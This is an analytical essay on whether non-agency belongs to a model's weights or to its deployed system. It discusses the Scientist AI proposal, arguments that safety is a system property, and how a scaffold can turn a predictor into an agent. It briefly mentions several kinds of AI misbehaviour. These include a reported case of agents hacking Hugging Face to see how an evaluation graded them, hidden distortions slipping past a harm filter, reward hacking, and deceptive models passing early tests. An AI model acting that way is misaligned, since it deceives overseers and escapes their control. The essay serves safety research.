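# Non-agency as a property of model weights or of the deployed system

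## Weights, scaffolding and the meaning of agency

A non-agentic AI predicts, explains or answers questions without pursuing goals. Some researchers want to build one as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where he is co-president. They proposed it because they fear that people could lose control of AI. Staying in operation and gathering resources will usually help a capable system reach its goal, whatever that goal is, so people who later want to stop the system may be unable to. An AI without goals would not create this problem by itself.

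"Non-agentic" can describe either a trained model, which is a large file of numbers, or the whole system of software, permissions and people in which the model is used. Bengio and LawZero hold that training determines whether a model is agentic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI safety in general is not a property of models. If the same is true of agency, "non-agentic model" is an incomplete description.

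### From weights to a working agent

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". Developers do not write these numbers by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes on its training examples.

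A model's weights define a mathematical function, which stays fixed after training unless someone trains the model further. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, coded as integers) and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. Ordinary code picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again until the reply is complete. Developers usually treat this whole process as one call to the model. The call is stateless, meaning it doesn't change the weights, and a later call with the same input starts from the same probabilities. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation only because software supplies the earlier messages again.

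A scaffold is the ordinary code that calls a model, gives it tools, and stores and acts on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

A scaffold can also carry out actions that a model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, handles a request such as adding a diagram to a project's documentation. Codex first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print the existing documentation file. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, appends the result to the prompt and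 calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final reply, which can take hundreds of rounds.

Let *f* be the function that the weights define and *h* the record so far. In each round, the model computes an output *a* = *f*(*h*). The scaffold carries out *a*, receives an observation *o*, and adds both to *h* for the next round. The function *f* stays the same in every round. Everything the system retains about its task, its progress and its earlier mistakes is in *h*. Codex resends *h* in full each round, or replaces it with a condensed version when it grows too long for the model to process.

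The effects such a loop can have also depend on choices made outside the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. Without access to the expense software, the model can read a receipt but not file it. The scaffold's instructions might forbid any submission without the user's confirmation. Users can always allow each kind of action, require approval for it or block it, and the same agent will have access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. These limits can have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the built-in command tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own restrictions.

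The operator is whoever decides how a model is deployed and what its outputs may affect. This could be the company that sells the product, a customer's IT department or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy of the weights. The deployed system consists of the weights, the scaffold, the interface, the permissions and the people who operate it.

### The three pillars of agency

A thermostat observes and acts in a loop, so a loop alone is not enough to make an agent of the worrying kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition behind the Scientist AI proposal. It names three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. The definition builds on earlier frameworks by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

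Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to acquire more of it and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. An AI on an isolated computer still has a few, because people read its outputs and may act on them. Connecting it to the internet adds many more.

Bengio and colleagues describe goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry, meaning that the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) has no goal when trained with the standard objective, but it has a preference if its designers count one class double.

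Suppose that 20% of a certain kind of medical scan show a tumour. The standard objective scores the classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and the average score is highest when the classifier reports 20%. If the designers count every tumour case double, the best report rises to 33%, although the scans are the same. (In general it moves from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*).) The extra 13 points reflect a judgement that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. This is a minimal sort of preference, since the classifier has no model of patients or treatments and plans nothing. A trace of goal-directedness seems easy to produce, and the danger presumably lies in much stronger forms of it.

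Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are a little more cautious in *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero, and expect a substantial reduction in risk. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental. A highly intelligent system that cannot act has no effect on events, and a system that can act but has no preferences has no reason to push events in any particular direction. This is persuasive when a pillar is entirely absent, but real designs will probably retain some of each, which is why the 2025 proposal restricts both affordances and goal-directedness.

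The definition does not specify whether each pillar comes from the weights or from the system around them. Intelligence comes mostly from the weights, and affordances come almost entirely from the scaffold and the permissions. Goal-directedness can come from either, as Bengio and colleagues accept. They hold that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, and that further training on human approval typically gives it some. They add that a scaffold can use even the original text predictor in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into each prompt.

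They also hold that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal. A single stateless call has no such state, but the Codex loop keeps one in the record it resends. A model's statelessness is therefore weak evidence about any system that contains it.

### Fragile glasses and door keys

Philosophers call a property a disposition when it concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because, roughly speaking, it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Non-agency in a model is similar, since it concerns how the model would respond to inputs it may never receive.

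According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), many philosophers have taken dispositions to be intrinsic, meaning that they depend on the thing itself and not on its surroundings. On this view, a fragile glass is fragile wherever it is placed. David Lewis held that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

A door key fits this picture less easily. Sydney Shoemaker observed that his key could lose its power to open his front door without changing at all, if somebody replaced the lock. Jennifer McKitrick's thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), adds the case of vulnerability, which an object loses when people build a fortress around it. Dispositions like these appear to be extrinsic. One reply is that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps whatever happens to the door. Park's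 *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) rejects extrinsic dispositions altogether, partly on the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. The encyclopedia entry favors McKitrick's view. The dispute matters little for AI, because both sides can describe the difference between the glass and the key.

Lewis's test is unusually practical for AI models because two copies of a weights file are exact duplicates. If non-agency is like fragility, both copies have it or neither does, regardless of who installs them. If it is like the key's power to open one door, one copy can be non-agentic inside a question-answering service while its duplicate, running in a loop like Codex's, is the core of an agent.

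A model may have a stable disposition to output a sensible next step whenever the prompt states a goal. This disposition is a property of the weights, so every copy of them has it. Whether anything carries out the step depends on the system in which the model is deployed.

A system's behavior does not always show whether its non-agency is a property of the weights or only of the deployed system. Good packing stops a fragile glass from breaking, but on the common view the glass remains fragile and the packing "masks" its fragility. An output filter could similarly mask goals trained into a model. Lewis describes the opposite case. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, yet it is not fragile. In the same way, a scaffold might produce goal pursuit from weights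 that contain no goals, and an observer could easily attribute it to the weights.

### The Scientist AI and three kinds of claim

The Scientist AI would have a trained core, the Predictor, and a scaffold of code around it. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. The training data separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of who claimed what, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training must also satisfy consequence-invariance, the requirement that it never select a model for the real-world effects of its outputs. Both measures are meant to prevent implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that arises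 in the weights without anyone specifying it. If a task requires some pursuit of goals, the designers write it into the scaffold as explicit agency, in code that people can read and audit. The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate the risk of harm from releasing an answer and withholds the answer if that risk is above a set limit. The Scientist AI is still a research programme. For instance, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states requirements for sorting the training data but gives no finished algorithm.

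A person who calls this design non-agentic could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim about the weights describes a disposition, like fragility. It concerns what a trained model would output, whatever anyone builds around it. For the Predictor, the claim would be that its probabilities never lean towards an outcome that the model prefers. Since the claim covers every possible input, tests on a sample cannot establish it, so LawZero argues from how training works. Even if the claim is true, it does not settle whether a deployed system is agentic. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system.

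A claim that the system is not an agent describes what one deployment of a model does. For example, a hospital might use the Predictor to answer questions about drug interactions, without connecting it to any software that acts on the answers. Engineers can check much of this by reading the scaffold and the permissions, without any theory of what training put into the weights. The claim could hold even if the model had goals of its own, provided the restrictions were tight enough. But it applies only to that deployment, so the engineers would have to check again whenever the operator added a tool.

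A claim about enforcement is that nobody with access to the weights will build a more dangerous system from them. It is mostly about people and the laws and security measures that constrain them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers with outside code, and feeding the results back in. They wrote that technical measures alone cannot deal with this, and called for legislation and international treaties. LawZero's announcement of its safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems from the argument.

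The difficulty of enforcement will depend a great deal on who holds the model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases a model's weights, and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. With the Scientist AI, there might be no safeguard to remove, because the guardrail operates through the scaffold. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could write a new scaffold without the guardrail.

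## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a model property

Whoever writes the scaffold around a model decides what information the model receives. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, based an argument about AI safety on this fact. They published it in March 2024 as *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology.

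Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which they considered pervasive in the field but rarely stated. They thought this assumption explained why companies relied so heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its flaws, and why policymakers were looking for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. They argued that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety has no meaning until someone specifies the context of its use.

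### The missing context

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of a phishing email can be ordinary, such as a note that mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the reader to open a document. The danger is in the document, which the phisher has no reason to show to the model. An honest project manager could send the model the same request. The developer can therefore either train the model to refuse all such requests, which would make it useless for much ordinary email, or let it help some phishers.

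This is because a model is a function. If the phisher and the manager send the same prompt *x*, the model computes the same *f*(*x*) for both. If training leads the model to refuse *x* with probability *r*, it will refuse a fraction *r* of the phishers and the same fraction of the honest users. More training can change *r*, but it cannot make the two fractions differ.

Whether to refuse then depends on three quantities that cannot be determined from the weights: the share *q* of these requests that come from malicious users, the harm *H* prevented by refusing one malicious user, and the benefit *B* lost by refusing one honest user. Refusal is worthwhile only if *qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*. If one request in 1,000 comes from a phisher, *H* must be more than 999 times as large as *B*.

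The argument is strongest when the adversary is careful. A careless phisher may paste in the malicious link or mention what the email is for, and developers can train a model to refuse then. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish their point from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. They accept that developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but a phisher who asks for a normal email doesn't need one.

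Their second example is bioweapons. Information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, they write, and the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. AI could help with this work, but most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping one.

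This example seems weaker to us than phishing because it depends heavily on the words "to be sure". A developer might settle for making the attacker's work harder. Presumably few people have innocent reasons to ask some questions, such as how to make a particular pathogen spread more easily, so *q* is relatively high and the total benefit lost is small. Refusing those questions could pass the test above even without providing a guarantee.

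The third example is disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never produced a false statement could still summarise news stories accurately for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. Because the harmful step comes after the model has finished, even a complete record of the user's prompts might not reveal it.

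### Recommendations and exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, of four, was to put defences against misuse primarily outside models, at the points where attackers use the outputs. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work equally well on emails written by people.

They also wanted decisions about releasing models to rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. In the inequality above, *H* should include only this added harm. With a larger group of researchers, they had judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images of people who have not consented. The judgement about vulnerabilities dates from early 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

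Narayanan and Kapoor think a company that keeps its weights private has one advantage, which is that it can monitor how people use the model. The company may then have context that the model lacked when it answered. An account's history of several hundred queries is much better evidence of intent than any single query, and investigators can work backwards from an attack that has already happened.

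Their other two recommendations concern red teaming. Since someone can always misuse a model, they proposed that testers find out what attackers can newly achieve, rather than whether misuse is possible, to give defenders early warning. They preferred outside testers because a developer that builds the best possible hacking pipeline around its own model may discover a danger it cannot train away, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

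The essay is narrower than its title and is mainly about misuse, including harmless-looking misuse such as students cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument also applies, "though less strongly", to many cases of bias, accidents, adversarial inputs and reward hacking (where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend), but they do not analyze these fully. They think studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong answers, for instance about elections.

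Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions even for misuse. They think models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included non-consensual sexual images of adults, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that the model has no way to verify whether the person shown has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal of nudity a worthwhile trade-off, because it inconveniences honest users less than a refusal to write email would. They also do not call red teaming or alignment training useless.

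### Safety as a system property in engineering

Safety engineers made a similar claim about physical systems long before. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure the reliability of a valve on a test bench, but according to Leveson, statements about its safety are meaningless without information about the plant that contains it. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and exists only in the whole system. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, repeats an example from the earlier book: a gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but in a crowded mall it is just as reliable and no longer safe.

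The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an accident can happen without any component failing. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software was written to treat these signals as evidence of landing, because that was what its programmers had been told they would mean, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson attributes the crash to system designers who had not considered this interaction, and notes that more reliable parts would not have prevented such an accident.

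This tradition supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general outlook, but it mostly concerns accidents, about which they claim less. No adversary was hiding information from the lander. Leveson's approach also leaves a large role for work on components. Engineers achieve safety by enforcing constraints on how components behave and interact, which may require changing the behaviour of one of them.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy compare the engineering tradition with current practice at AI companies. They call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because it assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail residents who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control for the same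 robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance starts.

In "upstream" safety work, developers assess a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen an application. They test, for example, whether it could help with a cyberattack or evade human control. McDermid and colleagues object that a capability can be dangerous, harmless or useful depending on its application. A model that can acquire resources to run more copies of itself might use them to produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer.

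An international standard for cars, ISO 26262, lets engineers assess a part before they know which car it will go into, as a "safety element out of context". One of the York researchers advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle only, or in some other arrangement. They found that covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a similar analysis would presumably be harder still.

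However, McDermid and colleagues do not want to abandon upstream work. They describe it as contributing to downstream safety and also having a role of its own. Application engineers can use tests on a model to learn which kinds of error to expect. Some hazards, such as the theft of a model's weights, affect many applications at once, and regulators of a single industry have neither the powers nor the capacity to deal with them. People can also use a general-purpose model directly, without any application engineer to assess the context. The York paper is perhaps the most useful version of the system view because it gives model-level evidence a definite role.

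### What the two authors have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They now break phishing into separate tasks, which are scanning social media, choosing targets, writing messages and exploiting stolen passwords. No single task is inherently malicious, and the information that connects them exists only in the attacker's orchestration code (a scaffold, in this report's terms).

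Narayanan and Kapoor also consider giving the model more context as a remedy. A model with extensive access to a user's personal data could better judge the user's intentions. But such access would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the access it needs, and would create new opportunities to steal the data.

AI agents complicate this argument somewhat. An attacker who uses one agent for an entire phishing campaign gives the model most of the missing context, because the targets, messages and stolen passwords appear in the record that the scaffold sends back to it. A careful attacker can still split the campaign into separate calls that look innocent. The protection that a model's refusals provide will therefore depend partly on how willing attackers are to give up the convenience of using one agent.

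The larger change in 2025 was that Narayanan and Kapoor extended their conclusion from misuse to misalignment, where an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user without anyone meaning harm. They argue that the primary defence "again, lies downstream", in measures such as better cybersecurity and protected infrastructure. The missing-context argument cannot support this extension by itself, because misalignment involves no malicious user hiding context from the model.

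Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system must perform reliably on less important tasks before anyone gives it consequential decisions, and that a system that misreads its instructions will fail on those earlier tasks. A deceptive model might pass the early tests and misbehave later. They acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage that they can examine a model's internals. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claim that control is sufficient without alignment.

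In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are more supportive of model-level work than their conclusion suggests. They write that they are "not against model alignment", which has reduced harmful and biased outputs and can hinder casual attackers. They also describe one training method, reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards a single objective over a long period, as notorious for producing misalignment. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings, but call research on alternatives important. The Scientist AI is a proposal for roughly this kind of alternative. So even on their view, the choice of training method can affect risk.

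In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government controls. They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best closed ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor would use any delay to strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology materials. The same month, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, defined a scaffold as the layer around a model that lets it act autonomously, which places autonomy largely outside the weights.

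They have also become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the "normal technology" framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, then devote more than 13,000 words to cases in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Their subject has shifted considerably since 2024, when they wrote mainly about people with bad intentions, but this is not a retraction of their earlier argument, which these incidents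 do not directly test.

### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024, the lawyer and AI governance researcher Cullen O'Keefe responded to the original essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that developers should sometimes intervene at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its deployment. He says that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful.

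O'Keefe and his opponents mean different things by a "model property". For O'Keefe, safety is a model property whenever changing the model is a sensible way to make people safer. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term to ask whether anyone can tell from the model alone that it is safe. Both can be right, just as a chemical plant's managers may sensibly buy a better valve even if, as Leveson holds, safety is not a property of the valve itself.

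In practice the disagreement is small. Both sides can support training models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, and Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a refusal of nudity. On phishing, O'Keefe's position does not commit him to a defence inside the model. It seems to us that he is right about the title, which is too sweeping for an essay with so many exceptions, but that his reply does not defeat the missing-context argument. They still differ over the default, since Narayanan and Kapoor treat model-level defences against misuse as secondary, whereas O'Keefe would decide case by case.

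Their argument applies poorly to interventions that keep a model from having a dangerous ability. Refusal requires the model to distinguish good uses from bad ones, but a model that lacks the ability cannot help anyone with it, whatever the context. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) covers such methods, including control of the training data and direct changes to the weights. Honest users lose the ability as well, so the trade-off between *H* and *B* still applies. The paper also lists as unsolved difficulties that much knowledge has both good and bad uses and that models can combine separate pieces of it. It recommends combining controls on data, weights and deployed systems, since each fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

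Reward hacking is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor than anything in O'Keefe's summary. If training has taught a model to seek a high score by unintended means, the cause lies at least partly in the weights, and the model may behave this way even for an honest user who has given it all the relevant context. Restrictions in the scaffold could still limit the damage, but the missing-context argument gives no reason to think developers could not have prevented the problem in training.

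## The case that agency belongs to the deployed system

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology is mainly about misuse and does not discuss agency. Although they have not made this argument themselves, one could extend their reasoning to claim that a model's weights do not determine whether anything pursues a goal, because that depends on what software and people do with the model's outputs.

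### One predictor in three systems

Suppose that a city has lost its electricity and the grid company is considering three restart procedures. A predictor with fixed weights receives six statements. Three of them say that a particular procedure would restore power by evening, and the other three say that it would cause serious harm, such as an explosion at a substation. The predictor returns these probabilities:

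| Procedure | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% |

System A prints the numbers and stops. System B carries out the procedure most likely to succeed, which is procedure 3. System C first rules out any procedure with more than a 1% risk of serious harm, then carries out the one most likely to succeed among the rest, which is procedure 2. The weights, questions and answers are identical in all three systems.

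Let *g* be a procedure's chance of success and *r* its chance of harm. System B picks the procedure with the highest *g*. System C picks the one with the highest *g* among those with *r* ≤ *t*, where *t* is 1%. C's chance of success is 35 percentage points lower than B's, and serious harm is 60 times less likely. If *t* were 0.2%, C would choose procedure 1. If *t* were below 0.1%, it would do nothing, and at 30% or more it would behave like B. The company can switch between B and C without retraining.

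The example also fits the definition of goal-directedness that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2025, in which holding a goal involves a choice between that goal and its negation. The predictor makes no such choice. When it gives a 90% chance that the power will return, it also gives a 10% chance that it won't, and these numbers are as useful to someone who wants the city to stay dark as to someone who wants the power back. The preference for restoring power is in one line of the scaffold. If a programmer changed "likeliest" to "least likely" in that line, System B would carry out procedure 1.

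System B acts only once, but a loop would make it persistent. If procedure 3 failed, the scaffold could add the failure to the context, query the predictor again and try whichever procedure now had the best chance of success. The scaffold would store the goal between attempts, and the predictor would remain stateless.

Narayanan and Kapoor's missing-context argument applies here almost unchanged. The predictor receives the same six statements in all three systems, so nothing in its input shows which system it is in. Training therefore cannot make it answer for A and refuse for B, just as training cannot make a model write the project manager's email and refuse the phisher's. A developer could train it to refuse every question about how to reach a goal, but the engineers who read A's printout need those answers.

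Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe safety is a property of models partly because that would be convenient. A company could then determine whether a model was safe enough to release, and it would be liable for harm only if its guarantee failed. A certificate of non-agency would have a similar appeal. But if System B blew up a substation, an accurate certificate for the predictor would do little to help assign responsibility, since the predictor's developer might never have seen the line of code that chose procedure 3.

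The example favors this position because it assumes that the predictor is accurate and that somebody has already thought of three procedures. In an open-ended task, something has to generate the options, and if that is another trained model, its own preferences could affect the list. The example shows that a scaffold can supply the goal, but not that goals never come from weights.

### What Bengio and colleagues concede

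The 2025 paper accepts most of what the example requires, including that a scaffold can give a goal to a pure text predictor, which then returns a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. Fornasiere and colleagues repeat the point in 2026 and say that this is easy to do. They explain that the model often behaves like an agent in such a context because it imitates humans, who are agents.

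This concession supports the system view less than it seems to. The scaffold supplies the goal, but the weights supply a learned pattern of how people pursue goals, and the Scientist AI's training is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people. The concessions about the Scientist AI itself matter more.

One of these is that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently". The inadvertent case is perhaps more troubling. A company might begin with a daily report of recommended actions. Later it adds a script that carries out the top recommendation to save time, and then includes yesterday's results in today's query to make the report more accurate. Each step is reasonable, and nobody has decided to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding in new observations could also give the system situational awareness, or knowledge of its own place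 in the world.

They say something similar when explaining why the Scientist AI should have no memory between queries. Someone could turn the system into an agent, they write, by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. They want to avoid this, at least where the Scientist AI should not be an agent at all. Whether the system is an agent would then depend on what the operator puts into the next query.

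Bengio and colleagues also accept that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may count as an agent because its answers inform the decisions of users, who do act. They add that this influence would be concerning if the oracle had goals of its own. For example, an oracle that tried to maximise its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable.

Even an oracle without goals can affect what it predicts. If it publicly reports a 95% chance that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it reports 2%, they leave their money where it is and the bank survives. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to give. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, the scaffold chooses among such self-fulfilling predictions using explicit criteria that people can audit. This moves a consequential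 choice out of the model and into the code around it, which is consistent with the view that agency belongs to the deployed system.

The 2025 paper even recommends something close to System C. It says that society may deploy powerful agents whether or not this is prudent, and it questions whether a guardrail alone would guarantee safety if such an agent hid its goals. For stronger guarantees, it suggests starting from "a Scientist AI turned into an agent", together with its guardrails. The paper evidently treats an agent built around a non-agentic model as one that could be safer than other agents, but it does not claim that the result would be a non-agent.

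LawZero can concede all this and still hold that training determines whether a model has goals. But it cannot infer from a non-agentic model that the deployed system is also non-agentic.

### Chess moves and advice

Bengio and colleagues announced their 2025 paper on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people interested in AI safety. Some commenters favored the view that agency belongs to the deployed system. Raymond D liked the direction of the work but thought the paper drew too sharp a distinction between agents and non-agents.

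Raymond D's main example is an AI that classifies chess moves by quality. Bengio and colleagues had used a chess-playing AI to illustrate goal-directedness and an ordinary classifier to illustrate its absence, but the same weights could serve as either. A training app might show a student the grade of every legal move, while a chess program could use the same grades to play the best move on each turn. According to Raymond D, relabelling the outputs from "classifications" to "moves" is enough to make the classifier an agent, without any change to the model.

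The classifier only grades moves, so it is more accurate to attribute the difference to the software that plays the chosen move. On this view, the chess program is System B with legal moves in place of restart procedures. A program that always played the worst-graded move would play badly with the same weights. The objection is less convincing if the classifier learned its grades by playing games for a reward, because the training would then have favoured outputs that lead to wins.

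Another commenter went further and wrote that the Scientist AI is an agent if people act on its advice "in any way", including by doing the experiments it suggests. This objection applies to one of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues propose, a research cycle in which the Scientist AI weighs competing theories and a separately trained generator proposes experiments that should help decide between them. Humans carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results join the data for the next round. Although humans do this part, the cycle as a whole seeks out some events (informative experiments) in preference to others.

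System A raises the same difficulty, because it "does nothing" only in the sense that its software does nothing. If the grid company's staff always carry out the procedure with the highest chance of success, without checking the column for harm, the company has System B with people doing the work of the code. If they do this only a fraction *c* of the time, the chance of serious harm from procedure 3 is 0.3*c* per blackout, or 27% when *c* is 0.9. If they first cross out every procedure with more than a 1% chance of harm, the company has System C.

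But "in any way" is much too broad. People carry umbrellas because of weather forecasts, but that doesn't make the forecasting model an agent. If a deployed system includes its human operators, then every useful tool belongs to a system that pursues its operators' goals. The system view needs a way to distinguish a person using a tool from a tool and its use forming a new agent.

In a third comment, a participant in the discussion compared the situation to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols he does not understand. One well-known response is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man does not. Similarly, the commenter suggested, a model might not be an agent while the model "plus the way it is used" is one. The commenter had in mind ways of using a model that nobody would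 call an agent on their own.

With this restriction the position is much more plausible. Neither the predictor nor a line of code that sorts three numbers is an agent, but together they form a system that selects actions for their expected results. Agency here is an emergent property in Leveson's sense. By contrast, an engineer who reads the printout, calls the hospitals and decides to wait until morning was already an agent, and the predictor is one of her tools. Staff who mechanically follow the top line are more like the sorting code, since the company could replace them with it and get the same behaviour. Many real cases will fall in between.

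In an even simpler example from the discussion, someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then does so. The only scaffold is copying and pasting, yet the result may be a machine that acts on its own for years. The commenter asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could still steer the world when people use it this directly. System B suggests that it could, although the goal would come from whoever asked the question or wrote the code.

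Raymond D thinks this can easily happen by accident, because any consistent causal process from an oracle's outputs to the world might be enough, even without feedback. Another participant replied that truth, not the effects of its answers, determines what an oracle outputs. This reply is central to the opposing view.

### Where the analogy with misuse fails

The phishing argument depends on which side lacks information. The phisher knows what the email is for, and the model does not.

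When a model has hidden goals, it is the operators who lack information. For a query *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the evidence supports, and suppose the model reports *f*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + *d*(*x*), where *d*(*x*) is a distortion in favour of an outcome that training has led the model to prefer. The weights determine *d*, so every copy of them has it. The operators see only *f*(*x*) and cannot tell how much of it is distortion. Nothing about the context prevents better training from making *d* zero, so the missing-context argument gives no reason here to look for the remedy outside the model.

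Suppose the predictor is distorted in favour of procedure 3 and reports a 0.8% chance of serious harm instead of 30%. System A prints a false reassurance. System C carries out procedure 3, because 0.8% is under the limit. An auditor could discover System B's goal by reading its scaffold, but would find no fault in System C's scaffold even after reading every line.

This is the difference between explicit and implicit agency. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* illustrates explicit agency with a loop that prompts a model to keep acting until a task is done. The argument from Systems A, B and C is about explicit agency. It assumes that the predictor is accurate, which excludes implicit agency.

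A defender of the system view could answer that tight restrictions make hidden goals harmless. Jeffrey Snover, a software engineer, argues along these lines in his blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error*. He holds that only systems can be safe or unsafe, and that AI is a component. If an app can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog", he writes, it doesn't matter how smart the model is or what it is "thinking". The same weights could be unsafe in a diagnostic tool for a rural emergency room without a doctor.

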